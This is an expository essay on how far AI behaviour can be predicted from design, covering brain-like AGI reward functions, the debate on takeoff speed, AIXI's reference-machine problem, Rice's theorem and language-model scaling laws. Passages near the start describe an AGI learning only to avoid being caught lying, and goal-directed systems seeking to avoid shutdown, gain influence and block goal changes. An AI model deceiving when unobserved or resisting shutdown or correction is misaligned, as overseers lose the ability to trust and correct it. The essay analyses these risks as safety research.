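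### What the reward function says about aims

A brain-like AGI would have a reward function, a piece of code that does the job of the steering part. Since programmers write it, it belongs to the design, and anyone with the code can read it before training begins. Byrnes sorts the drives that a reward function could contain into three groups:

| Drives | Needed for intelligence? | Found in people? | Expected in brain-like AGI? |
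|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity, perhaps attention to speech and other human activity | Probably, at least early in training | Yes | Yes |
| Sympathy, guilt, a sense of fairness, hunger, fear of spiders | No | Yes | Only if builders learn how they work and add them |
| Raising a bank balance, inventing a better solar cell | No | No | If builders choose them |

Byrnes expects builders to include the first group because the system won't work without it, and to add drives from the third group because they are useful or profitable. Nobody yet knows how to write the social drives in the second group as code, so he expects brain-like AGI to have "radically nonhuman" motivations by default. As evidence that intelligence doesn't require human social drives, he cites high-functioning sociopaths, who can plan and reason well and can explain what is fair without caring about it.

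Byrnes's summary of his revisions, *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, gives a simple case where a system's aims can be predicted from its reward function. If the reward is always zero, a reinforcement learning system such as the game-playing program MuZero will act at random forever and never develop an aim such as fighting for justice. More generally, Byrnes argues that a system will not come to care about people for their own sake if nothing in its reward function leads it to.

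Predicting what a system will care about is harder. The system chooses between plans using a value function, a learned estimate of how much reward each plan will bring. In *The technical alignment problem* (2026), Byrnes explains that many value functions can fit the same history of rewards. Suppose the programmers penalise an AGI every time they catch it lying. It could learn that lying is bad or that getting caught is bad. If they have caught every lie so far, both lessons fit the rewards perfectly, but they would lead to different behaviour once the AGI could lie without anyone finding out.

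The value function can also go wrong if the system credits a reward to the wrong cause, as superstitious people do, or if its aims shift when its understanding of the world changes. For example, an AGI that wants to do whatever its owner wants might learn enough psychology to realise that its owner wants contradictory things. We couldn't predict from its reward function what it would do next.

But Byrnes does think we can predict some steps an AGI would take towards its aims. An AGI that wants to cure cancer and one that wants to build a better solar cell both have a reason to avoid being switched off, to gain money and influence, and to stop anyone from changing their goals. This applies to systems that care about what happens in the future, especially weeks or months ahead. Byrnes concedes that people also have other kinds of preferences, and that a brain-like AGI might too. His prediction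 that its aims would be dangerous is therefore less certain than his prediction that they wouldn't be human.

Cannell starts from a similar picture of the cortex but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about aims. He says that data is "all that matters" in the end, and that controlling the training is the most natural way to control the result. He proposes raising AGIs in simulated worlds without computers, then moving the designs that behave well to riskier worlds and eventually to the real one. Byrnes thinks this puts too much weight on childhood, because a brain-like AGI would keep learning after its release. In his view, its behaviour would therefore depend in the long run on its reward function and the real world, much as grown children drop their parents' rules that no longer suit them.

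Neither has tested this on a brain-like AGI, since none exists. Cannell does not dismiss rewards altogether, and admits that builders would still have to work out how people acquire values. But the disagreement shows that people who agree about the learning part of an architecture can still make very different predictions about what a system will pursue.

### Why building one might be easier than understanding the brain

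Byrnes argues in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* (2020) that the failure to predict a roundworm's behaviour doesn't mean brain-like AGI is centuries away, because builders need to know what a useful circuit does but not everything about how it does it. For example, neuroscientists still can't fully explain the stomach rhythms of crabs and lobsters, but a programmer can write a rhythm in a single line of code.

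Evolution can produce designs that are very hard to explain. In 1996 Adrian Thompson used simulated evolution to design a circuit with just 37 logic gates. It did a job that seems impossible with so few parts, apparently by using electrical side effects that a human designer would have tried to avoid. Neurons offer many more such side effects. Byrnes still expects the main principles of human intelligence to be easier to understand than the whole nervous system of a microscopic worm. People who study intelligence know which abilities they want to explain, whereas any detail of a worm's nervous system might be an accident, or might help in a situation that arises once in five generations.

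Builders also don't need to understand what the brain has learned. In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety series just finished*, Byrnes compares understanding the brain well enough to build brain-like AGI to knowing how to train a convolutional network. A fairly short program can train one, even though the trained network may contain thousands of features that nobody designed. Byrnes expects the brain's learning algorithm to be simple too, because it has to rely on very general facts, for example that patterns tend to recur and that things are made of other things. He doubts that people could have invented quantum mechanics if their brains relied on a complicated set of tricks for surviving on the savannah.

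This is a good argument against demanding a complete explanation of the brain first. It is less convincing as evidence that the algorithm is within reach. Byrnes notes that there are dozens of contradictory theories of what the layers of the cortex do, and that the simulations based on them are toy models. The argument is weakest for the steering part, because Byrnes admits that instincts may have no tidy explanation, including the social drives that he thinks might make an AGI care about people. Building a brain-like AGI could therefore be much easier than building a safe one.

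### Monty

Jeff Hawkins's Thousand Brains Project has built a working system, Monty, based on his theory of the cortex. Hawkins believes that the cortex consists of many copies of one module, the cortical column, and that each column learns its own models of objects by sensing them from different places as the animal moves. Monty, named after Mountcastle, has modules that work similarly. Each one receives a small patch of an object at a time, along with the patch's position and orientation, and uses this information to build a three-dimensional model. To recognise an object, the system moves its sensor and rules out possibilities until one remains. If it has several modules, they vote on what the object is.

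The project tested Monty on 77 household objects, each learned from 14 orientations. Monty could then recognise the objects in new orientations, and voting reduced the number of movements it needed. Monty could also learn objects one after another without forgetting the earlier ones, whereas a vision transformer that learned them in the same order forgot much of what it had learned.

These results support the idea that brain-inspired modules can learn quickly from little data. But recognising mugs and tools is far from general intelligence, and Monty's designers decided in advance that it would represent objects in three dimensions and that its modules would vote. The tests show that this design works for objects, but not that copies of the same module could learn language or mathematics, which is the claim Hawkins's theory most depends on.

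### From first results to superintelligence

Byrnes thinks superintelligence would follow very quickly if someone found the brain's learning method. He believes intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that language models lack. Once a system with that core does anything impressive, he expects it to need only 0 to 30 more person-years of research to reach superintelligence, which he describes as figuring things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. The scenario AI 2027 puts the same gap at millions of person-years.

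Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. Its design has to fit in a small genome and changed little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, yet it enabled people to invent farming, computers and rockets. He also compares brain-like AGI to AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but getting it far beyond took little more. Byrnes says a language model gets nearly all its ability from imitating human text, which gives it powerful skills early but makes it hard to go beyond what people already know. That limit looks less firm now that language models prove new theorems.

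Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that a simple method can still take a long time to find. He estimates that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, which took many years of research to develop. He expects developers to first build weaker, less efficient versions of a brain-like method and combine them with language models. Early versions might need 1,000 times as much computing as a brain to match top experts. Closing that gap would take time, which is his answer to Byrnes's challenge to name something that would slow progress down.

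Greenblatt also reads the history of Go differently. Go programs took years to progress from ordinary human play to the level of the best players, and imitating human games helped. He estimates that AlphaZero gained two to four standard deviations of human skill for each tenfold increase in computing. For AI systems that match the best people, he expects a gain of about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. At that rate, going from the level of the best person to three standard deviations above it would take 2.5 tenfold increases, or about 300 times as much computing. That could require a lot of new hardware, even if it needs no new ideas.

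Byrnes doubts that imitation would help a brain-like system. When a person hears something they don't understand, they ask about it, whereas a language model in training learns to repeat it. He thinks that giving a brain the habit of repeating what it doesn't understand would make it learn worse. Greenblatt answers that people do learn from others in ways they aren't aware of, and that builders only have to find some way to use human data, even if the brain doesn't use it that way. Greenblatt's argument seems more convincing, because builders would have a strong incentive to try any combination of imitation and brain-like learning that worked.

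Greenblatt and Byrnes disagree less about speed than the person-year estimates suggest. Greenblatt expects the transition to take between six months and a few years, with some chance of a decade, while Byrnes expects at most about two years. They disagree more about what will come before the transition. Greenblatt expects increasingly useful systems to give people some warning, but Byrnes thinks the new method may look irrelevant until it is nearly finished.

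The estimate of 0 to 30 person-years also depends on what counts as impressive. Byrnes calls a system impressive if it does something important that language models can't. As language models improve, a new system has to be better to meet that standard, and less work remains to get from there to superintelligence. The estimate could therefore be right without showing that the core of intelligence is simple.

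In 2008 Yudkowsky raised a more basic objection to brain-inspired projects. He argued that sharing one feature with the brain, such as a network of simple units working in parallel, is no reason to expect a system to share the brain's intelligence. The objection applies to Monty's columns and to any untrained network that resembles the visual cortex. It applies less directly to Byrnes, who wants to reproduce the whole method that makes people intelligent.

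But Byrnes still has to know when the method is complete. A commenter in the debate with Greenblatt pointed out that evolution improves brains in small steps, so each part should have been useful when it first appeared. Another replied that engineers invented the steam engine gradually, but someone copying a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. If brains are like that, a project could look unimpressive for years and then suddenly succeed, as Byrnes expects, but its builders would have no reliable way to tell how many pieces were still missing.

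## AIXI: an agent defined by a formula

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI, an artificial agent whose design takes nothing from the brain. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, he combined a mathematical rule for predicting with one for choosing, and argued that the result is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". No computer can run AIXI, but its whole design can be written as a one-line formula, so people can prove things about its behaviour without building or training anything. They have proved that it learns to predict the results of its own actions, but also that a choice the theory leaves open can make it behave almost arbitrarily.

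### Building the formula

At each step, AIXI acts, and its environment responds with an observation and a numerical reward. AIXI is designed to collect as much total reward as possible over a set number of steps. It starts with only one assumption about the environment, that some computer program could generate the responses.

AIXI treats every program as a possible description of its environment. It keeps the programs that, given its actions so far, would have produced exactly the observations and rewards it received. Infinitely many programs always pass this test, and they give different predictions of what comes next.

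AIXI gives each program a weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the program's length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. Ray Solomonoff introduced this weighting in 1964 as a way to predict sequences. It is a precise version of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits is the best. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a test question that asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, but 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, and then gives 58.

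Finally, AIXI plans. For each action, it works out how much reward would follow under each program if it kept choosing well as it learned more. It averages these amounts using the weights and takes the action with the highest average. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, write the whole procedure as

aₜ = arg max Σ … max Σ [rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ] Σ 2^−ℓ(q)

The "arg max" picks the next action, and each later "max" picks a later one. The sum after each runs over the observations and rewards that might follow that action. The bracket adds up the rewards over the steps AIXI looks ahead. The last sum runs over every program q that fits both the real history and the imagined future.

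### Two buttons and three programs

Suppose AIXI can press a red or a green button, 11 times in total. To keep the sums short, assume only three programs are possible. Each program's share in the table is its weight, scaled so that the three shares add up to 1.

| Program | Length | Weight | Red pays | Green pays | Share at the start | Share after red pays 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 bit | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0 | 4/6 | 4/5 |
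| B | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.5 | 1 | 1/6 | 1/5 |
| C | 3 bits | 1/8 | 1 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |

Starting with red gives an expected total reward of 6.92, and starting with green gives 6.83, so AIXI presses red. It receives a reward of 0.5, which rules out C.

With ten presses left, pressing red every time would bring an expected total of 5. Pressing green once, and then whichever button turned out better, would bring an expected 1/5 × 10 + 4/5 × 4.5 = 5.6. AIXI therefore presses green, even though it assigns a probability of 4/5 to green paying nothing. With only one press left, it would choose red, for an expected 0.5 instead of 0.2. AIXI explores when it has enough time left to use what it might learn, although the formula contains no separate instruction to explore.

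### A score for intelligence

Legg and Hutter used the same weights to measure the intelligence of any agent, which they describe informally as its ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every computable environment μ whose total reward cannot exceed 1. V is the agent's expected total reward in μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes μ.

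The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low. Describing chess takes a fairly long program, so chess has little weight, and Deep Blue fails at everything else. A simple agent that remembers which action has led to the best rewards after each observation scores higher, because it can exploit basic patterns in many environments. It would score higher still if it remembered more of its history or planned further ahead.

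AIXI has the highest possible score, but the measure weights environments just as AIXI does. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that another agent may do better in a particular environment, though none can beat AIXI on this weighted average. The weights can also be disputed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for example, rejects Occam's razor as a basis for defining intelligence.

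### What follows from the definition

AIXI's predictions about the results of its own actions must become accurate. Veness and colleagues prove that if the shortest program for the true environment has K bits, the expected squared errors in AIXI's probabilities, added up over all time, total at most K ln 2. If K is 1,000, the total is at most 693, so the errors must shrink towards zero. The bound doesn't guarantee that AIXI will learn what would have happened if it had acted differently.

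A stronger result holds for agents that apply AIXI's method to a smaller set of environments instead of to all programs. A policy, or rule for choosing actions, is self-optimising for such a set if its expected future reward approaches the best possible as experience grows, whichever of those environments it is in. Hutter proved in 2002 that the agent is self-optimising if any policy could be self-optimising with the experience the agent collects (Kim and Lee, *A Model-Free Universal AI*, 2026). The agent achieves this, for example, in environments with a limited memory and fixed rules, where no mistake is permanent, if it plans further and further ahead as time passes.

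The result does not cover AIXI itself, which considers all computable environments, because no policy is self-optimising for all of them. For example, in one environment pressing red first brings full reward forever and pressing green first brings none, while in another the buttons are reversed. An agent cannot find out which of the two it is in before its first press, which fixes all its later reward.

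### Why no computer can run AIXI

To apply the formula, AIXI has to find every program that fits its history. Some programs run forever without producing the next output, and Alan Turing proved that no method can always distinguish these from programs that are merely slow. Even without this obstacle, there would be too many futures to consider. With four possible actions and 16 possible responses at each step, the next ten steps could go in more than 10¹⁸ ways.

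*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes a computable version of AIXI, called AIXItl, which considers only programs up to length l and runs each for at most time t per step. Its computing time is around t × 2ˡ. If l is 100 bits, about a dozen typed characters, that is more than 10³⁰ times t.

Veness and colleagues built the first practical approximation of AIXI. It uses simple models instead of all programs, and these predict the next bit of experience from at most the last 32 to 96 bits, depending on the game. It samples possible futures rather than checking all of them. The same program learned tic-tac-toe against an opponent who moved at random, a poker game with three cards, and a version of Pac-Man in which it could see only part of the maze. It needed 500,000 steps of experience to play tic-tac-toe near-perfectly and 5 million for the poker game. In Pac-Man it learned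 to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill.

This approximation needed the tuning that AIXI avoids. Veness and colleagues chose the length of memory, the number of steps to look ahead and the rate of exploration separately for each game. They had to make the program take some random actions, because it couldn't look far enough ahead to account for the benefit of exploring. They thought it unrealistic to expect the program to handle real images or sound. Anyone who builds AGI from this theory will have to make similar choices, and the system's behaviour will depend on them as well as on the formula.

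### The choice of reference machine

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. AIXI's formula measures length on a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The theory leaves the choice of machine open, although Hutter called it "parameter-free".

For pure prediction, the choice of machine makes only a limited difference. A translator of fixed length lets one machine run another's programs, so switching machines changes the length of the shortest program, and therefore the limit on the number of wrong predictions, by a bounded amount. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that AIXI has no such protection. A predictor sees what comes next whatever it guessed, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it took, so a bad starting assumption can stop AIXI from ever collecting the evidence against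 it.

In their first construction, AIXI counts rewards only from its first m steps and has two actions, 0 and 1. The altered machine requires every program to begin with a string of m extra bits, one for each step. If a bit is 1, the machine swaps the agent's action at that step for the other one before passing it to the rest of the program. With one step, every program has two equally long versions, one with the buttons swapped, so red and green have the same expected reward. With m steps, there is a version for every pattern of swaps, so all actions tie at every step. AIXI's choice then depends only on its tie-breaking rule, which could select any action.

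Leike and Hutter call this machine unnatural because even its shortest program is longer than m bits. The trick also fails if AIXI's lifetime increases while the machine stays the same.

Their second construction can affect AIXI for much longer. Choose any policy that a computer can follow, such as doing nothing. Now imagine an environment, called ν, that behaves like AIXI's usual weighted mixture of environments, called ξ, for as long as AIXI follows the policy. After the first departure from it, ν gives no reward ever again. Leike and Hutter build a new mixture

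ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

where ε is a small positive number. They prove that some reference machine produces this mixture, which they call the dogmatic prior.

While AIXI follows the policy, ν and ξ make identical predictions, so no observation can change their relative weights. If ε is 0.01, AIXI keeps assigning a 99% probability to losing all future reward if it departs from the policy even once. Its expected reward from departing is then at most 0.0099 out of a maximum of 1, so it follows the policy as long as it expects a reward of more than 0.01 from doing so.

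Suppose, in the two-button example, that program H gives a reward of 0.5 for red but nothing for any button once the agent has pressed green. On an ordinary machine, H might be 12 bits long and have little effect. On another machine, H might take 1 bit, program A 3 bits and program B 5 bits. All three programs predict the same reward for red, so their shares stay at 16/21, 4/21 and 1/21 however often the agent presses it. With ten presses left, the expected total reward is 1.33 for trying green and 5 for staying with red. AIXI therefore never tries green, even if B is true and green would have given twice the reward.

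A dogmatic AIXI can do worse than chance. If its policy predicts every third bit of a sequence correctly and gets the rest wrong, it earns a third of the reward, while random guessing would earn half. On Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure, an AIXI built with one reference machine can score almost the minimum when the measure's weights are based on another, and an agent that does nothing can score almost the maximum if the weights are based on a suitable machine.

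Hutter had proved that, whichever universal Turing machine is used, AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter also undermined this claim, by showing that every policy is Pareto optimal. For any policy and any rival, there is an environment that rewards the policy and punishes the rival at the point where they act differently.

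Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds a choice of weights that stops AIXItl from acting at all.

These machines are contrived, and nobody would choose one by accident, but it is hard to say in general which machines are acceptable. Requiring short translators to and from some standard machine would not exclude all the dogmatic ones. With ε at 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only 7 extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. The translator in the other direction has to describe the policy, which takes few bits if the policy is to do nothing. Someone would also have to choose the standard machine. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) offers only a partial answer, a condition that any class of natural machines would have to meet.

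AIXI's behaviour can't always be predicted from its formula alone. The formula leaves only the reference machine unspecified, but that choice can determine whether the agent learns to succeed or does nothing. In practice the choice acts as an inductive bias, which experience doesn't always correct.

### Attempts at repair

Most repairs make the agent explore more. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, from 2013, comes close to the best possible reward on average over time, whatever the reference machine. But Leike and Hutter note that it has to take actions it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can also come close to the best possible reward by falling into a trap, because even the best policy gets little reward once the agent is trapped.

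*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points to another repair, Thompson sampling. The agent picks one environment at random, favouring more likely ones, and acts for a while as if that one were real. An agent with dogmatic weights would sometimes pick an environment without the punishment, and so would eventually test whether the punishment was real.

Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI, has no model of its environment. It predicts how much reward will follow each action, usually takes the best one, and occasionally acts at random. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can come within any chosen margin of the best possible future reward and stay there. AIXI can't always do this because it never acts at random. Any agent that never does so fails in some environments when the margin is below a quarter of the maximum reward.

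The random actions can be rare. For a margin of 0.1, and rewards that lose 1% of their value with each step of delay, Kim and Lee's theorem allows AIQI to act at random once in 10,000 steps. But the theorem puts no limit on how long AIQI takes to succeed. It also requires the true pattern of rewards to be among those AIQI considers, and that pattern depends partly on AIQI's own behaviour. Since the theorem compares AIQI with the best anyone could do from its current position, it doesn't rule out a random action leading into a trap.

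The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) explores by letting a mentor act in its place for a shrinking share of the time. This should avoid the worst accidents if the mentor is careful. It also makes the agent's behaviour depend on the mentor, whose habits nobody could deduce from the formula.

### Knowing the result without the moves

Yampolskiy (2019) notes in *Unpredictability of AI* that Deep Blue's developers did not know every move it would make, only that it would try to win. Anyone who also knows that a program is much stronger than its opponent can predict that it will win, as Vinge's Principle implies.

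Rough guesses about a chess champion's moves are not enough to predict that the champion will win. In Yudkowsky's thought experiment, an amateur lists how likely the champion is to make each move in every position, and a machine plays by drawing moves at random with those probabilities. The amateur's predictions for the next move are the same for both players, but the amateur should still expect the champion to win, because the champion picks each move for where it leads and the machine will sometimes draw a blunder.

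To predict the result, we therefore need to know both an agent's aim and its ability. Deep Blue had the same aim when it lost its match against Garry Kasparov in 1996 as when it won the rematch in 1997. Similarly, an AIXI with dogmatic weights seeks reward as single-mindedly as any other AIXI, but someone who knew only its aim would expect it to get far more reward than it does.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

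People who claim that AI is unpredictable in principle often cite a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951. It concerns properties of what a program does, not how its code is written, that some programs have and others lack. For any such property, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether that program has it.

A simple case shows why. Suppose a checker could determine, for any program, whether it ever prints a 1. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P with its output hidden and then prints a 1. The new program prints a 1 if and only if P finishes, so the checker could be used to determine whether P finishes. Turing proved that no method can do this for every program.

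The theorem rules out a single method that works for every program. People can still prove things about a particular program, as Minsky and Papert did when they showed that a single artificial neuron can never compute XOR. They can also build checkers that sometimes return "don't know".

Many systems also stop after a fixed number of steps, as a neural network does when it computes one output. In principle, someone could test such a system on every possible input. That takes four tests for the two-input unit, but more than 10³⁰ for a network whose input is 100 black or white dots. In practice, a complete check of a large network is usually impossible because it would require too many computations, a limit that Rice's theorem does not address.

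### Can anyone predict a smarter agent?

Yampolskiy's own proof extends Vinge's Principle from chess to every decision, without using Rice's theorem. He argues that anyone who could accurately predict a superintelligence would be just as intelligent, but a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

The argument is convincing if it means that no person can work out every decision in advance by thought alone, but it doesn't show that people can't predict many of them. A beginner can predict a grandmaster's move when only one move is legal, and can often guess that the grandmaster will recapture after losing a piece. Someone with a copy of a chess program and a faster computer could also find out the program's next move before it is played, without understanding chess. Yampolskiy could reply that this person has to run the program to learn what it will do, which is little help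 if running it is dangerous.

Yampolskiy concedes that statistical predictions can do better than chance, and that people can often predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. He also cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who studied simple simulated systems whose details nobody can predict without running them step by step, and found that some of these systems are predictable on a larger scale. His proof therefore applies to individual outputs, and much less to whether a system will work, how well it will perform or what goals it will pursue.

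He still concludes that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". That doesn't follow from the proof, because builders can sometimes limit what a system does without predicting its choices. A chess program can do no harm, however clever it is, if it can only make legal moves on a simulated board. The argument is stronger for an agent that can use the internet or talk to people, because it has too many options for its builders to list the harmful ones, and they can't forbid a strategy they wouldn't recognise as harmful.

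## Language models: performance forecast from size, data and computation

A language model learns to predict the next piece of a text, and its builders can often forecast, before training it, how well it will do this. They fit a formula with a few constants to results from small models, then apply it to a large one. The forecasts work well for the large model's average error but are a poor guide to which skills it will have. They also use little information about the architecture apart from its size.

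Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It passes these lists through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The first part, attention, scores how relevant each earlier token is to the current one and mixes in information from those tokens according to their scores. For example, in "Anna went home because she was tired", attention can carry information from "Anna" to "she". The second part, a small network similar to the one that computed XOR, processes each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model gives every possible next token a probability.

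A model's loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. If p is 1/2, the loss for that token is 0.69, and if p is 1/10, it is 2.30.

### A formula with five constants

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 transformers and fitted this formula to their losses:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

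N is the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what people will write. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from its limited training. The constants A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The team estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

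Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so a builder with a fixed computing budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. The team used its results to predict that a model a quarter the size of Gopher, an existing model with 280 billion parameters, would do better if trained on about four times as much text, with similar computation. They then trained that model, Chinchilla, to test the prediction.

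| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Loss of a perfect predictor (E) | 1.690 | 1.690 |
| Extra loss from limited size | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Extra loss from limited training | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss, 2022 constants | 1.993 | 1.937 |
| Predicted loss, 2024 constants | 2.000 | 1.974 |

With the 2022 constants, Chinchilla's smaller size raises its predicted loss by 0.031 relative to Gopher's, but its additional training data lowers it by 0.088. The net reduction of 0.057 means that Chinchilla should typically give the correct token about 6% more probability than Gopher does. As predicted, Chinchilla beat Gopher on every part of a large collection of test texts, and by more than seven percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

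The last row of the table uses constants from *Chinchilla Scaling*, in which Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the original results from the colours of points in a published chart. They estimated E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. The original team had rounded its published exponents too much, and its fitting program had stopped too early to find the best values. The published formula gives an optimal ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, although the team used 20 for Chinchilla. The new constants give about 20, which agrees with the original team's other two methods.

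The two sets of constants give similar losses for Gopher and Chinchilla, even though B is five times larger in the second. Their predictions differ more for larger models. For a model with 1 trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens, the first set gives a loss of 1.80 and the second 1.88. The first figure is lower than the loss the second set gives for a perfect predictor, so at least one set must be wrong about what larger models can achieve.

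Many builders now deliberately train models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the 20-token rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but a smaller model with far more training is cheaper to run.

### How far the forecasts reach

In the earlier *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found that a transformer's loss depends much more on its size than on its shape. One of their models had 48 layers, each 1,600 numbers wide, and another had 6 layers, each 4,288 wide. Both had between 1.3 and 1.5 billion parameters, and their losses were within 3% of each other.

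In their formula, doubling a model's size lowers its loss by only 5%, so a 3% improvement is equivalent to making the model about 50% larger. Shape may also affect performance on specific tasks more than it affects loss. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022) cites work by Tay and colleagues in which a network's depth had an unusually strong effect on how well it did specific tasks.

Kaplan and colleagues also gave advice on using more computation that turned out badly. For ten times the computation, they recommended a model 5.5 times larger, trained on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing model size and text equally, by about 3.2 times each. They attributed part of the disagreement to the earlier team's use of the same learning rate schedule for every model, which made short training runs look less effective than they could have been.

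The best-known forecast is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after training began, OpenAI very accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code from models trained with at most 1/10,000 of the computation. It also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems, using models trained with at most 1/1,000 of the computation. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six levels of difficulty. The predictions were good at every level except the easiest, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. OpenAI withheld the model's size and the computation used, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation.

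Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, tested the Chinchilla formula more strictly. It described the original runs well when fitted to all of them, but when they fitted it only to the smaller runs, its predictions got worse for the larger ones, which used up to 50 times more computation. They propose a formula based on a simplified model of the training process that also accounts for how many examples the network sees at each step. In their own experiments, it predicted loss more accurately than the Chinchilla formula at computing budgets up to 1,000 times larger than those used to fit it.

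The older formula did better in *Olmo Hybrid*, where Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted it to models with up to about 1 billion parameters and compared its predictions with the results of much larger models. The error was 0.28% for a transformer with 7 billion parameters and 1.69% for one with 32 billion. Training the 32-billion-parameter model took about a thousand times more computation than the largest run in the fit.

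Percentage errors make these forecasts look more accurate than they are, because most of the loss is the part that no model can remove. With the 2022 constants, someone who predicted that Chinchilla would have only this part of the loss would have been off by just 13%. Merrill and colleagues predicted a loss of 2.05 for the 32-billion-parameter model, and the actual loss was 2.02. That error is about as large as the difference they found between two competing architectures. A forecast that is accurate enough for planning a budget can therefore be too rough for choosing a design.

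### Reusing settings from a small model

Builders can reuse a small model's learning rate in a large one only if they adjust for the network's width, because the same change to each weight has a larger effect in a wider network. Suppose a unit has 100 inputs, all equal to 1. If a training step adds 0.01 to each weight, the unit's total rises by 1. With 10,000 inputs, the same step would raise it by 100, which could ruin training. Dividing the step by the network's width keeps the effect the same.

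A method called μP works out adjustments like this for each layer. *σTransfer* (2026) describes how Greg Yang and colleagues used it to find settings on a model with 40 million parameters, then used those settings to train one with 6.7 billion. The search took about 7% as much computation as one full training run.

This is a success for theory, but it has limits. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) notes that the best architecture, training length and number of examples per step don't necessarily carry over from small models to large ones. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites recent research finding that the method helps mainly early in training unless builders also adjust weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small. The full theory may not be necessary. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) found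 that the usual way of setting up a network transfers almost as well if builders change only the learning rate of the layer that turns tokens into numbers.

### The same data with a different architecture

To find out how much architecture matters, researchers have to change it while keeping the data and computation the same. Merrill and colleagues compared transformers with hybrids that replace three of every four attention layers with recurrent layers. A recurrent layer processes the text in order and keeps a fixed-size running summary, whereas attention can access earlier tokens directly.

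Their hybrid with 7 billion parameters reached the same loss on web text as a similar transformer after 35% fewer tokens, and the same MMLU score after 49% fewer. A few of the two models' training settings differed, so the team also trained smaller models on identical data, changing only the architecture, and fitted the formula to each type. The exponents were statistically indistinguishable. When the team gave both types the same exponents, B was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer. Because the shared exponent was only 0.22, this 12% difference means the hybrid needs over 40% less text to make the third term equally small.

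The advantage is less certain at larger scales. For a training budget of 10²² operations, the team projected that the hybrid's loss would be 0.042 lower, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.14 lower to 0.06 higher.

*Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) finds that the hybrid's advantage over the transformer is clearest on open-class words, such as nouns and verbs. The transformer is competitive, and sometimes better, when the next token repeats earlier text or closes an open structure, such as a bracket.

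Theory correctly predicted one difference between the architectures. Merrill and colleagues studied a task in which a series of instructions rearranges a set of pointers, and the model must then look up the value one of them leads to. They proved that, assuming some widely believed conjectures about computation, hybrids can represent a general solution to this task but transformers and purely recurrent networks cannot. When they trained all three, the hybrid stayed almost perfect as the task got harder, while the other two got worse. Like the proof about XOR, this proof uses the architecture to show what a network can't do. The team still had to train the hybrid to show that it would learn the solution it could represent.

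Larger changes in architecture can matter much more. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that were common before them. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a fairly easy target loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Most of the later improvements tested, such as new activation functions, each reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two, and the reduction didn't grow with scale.

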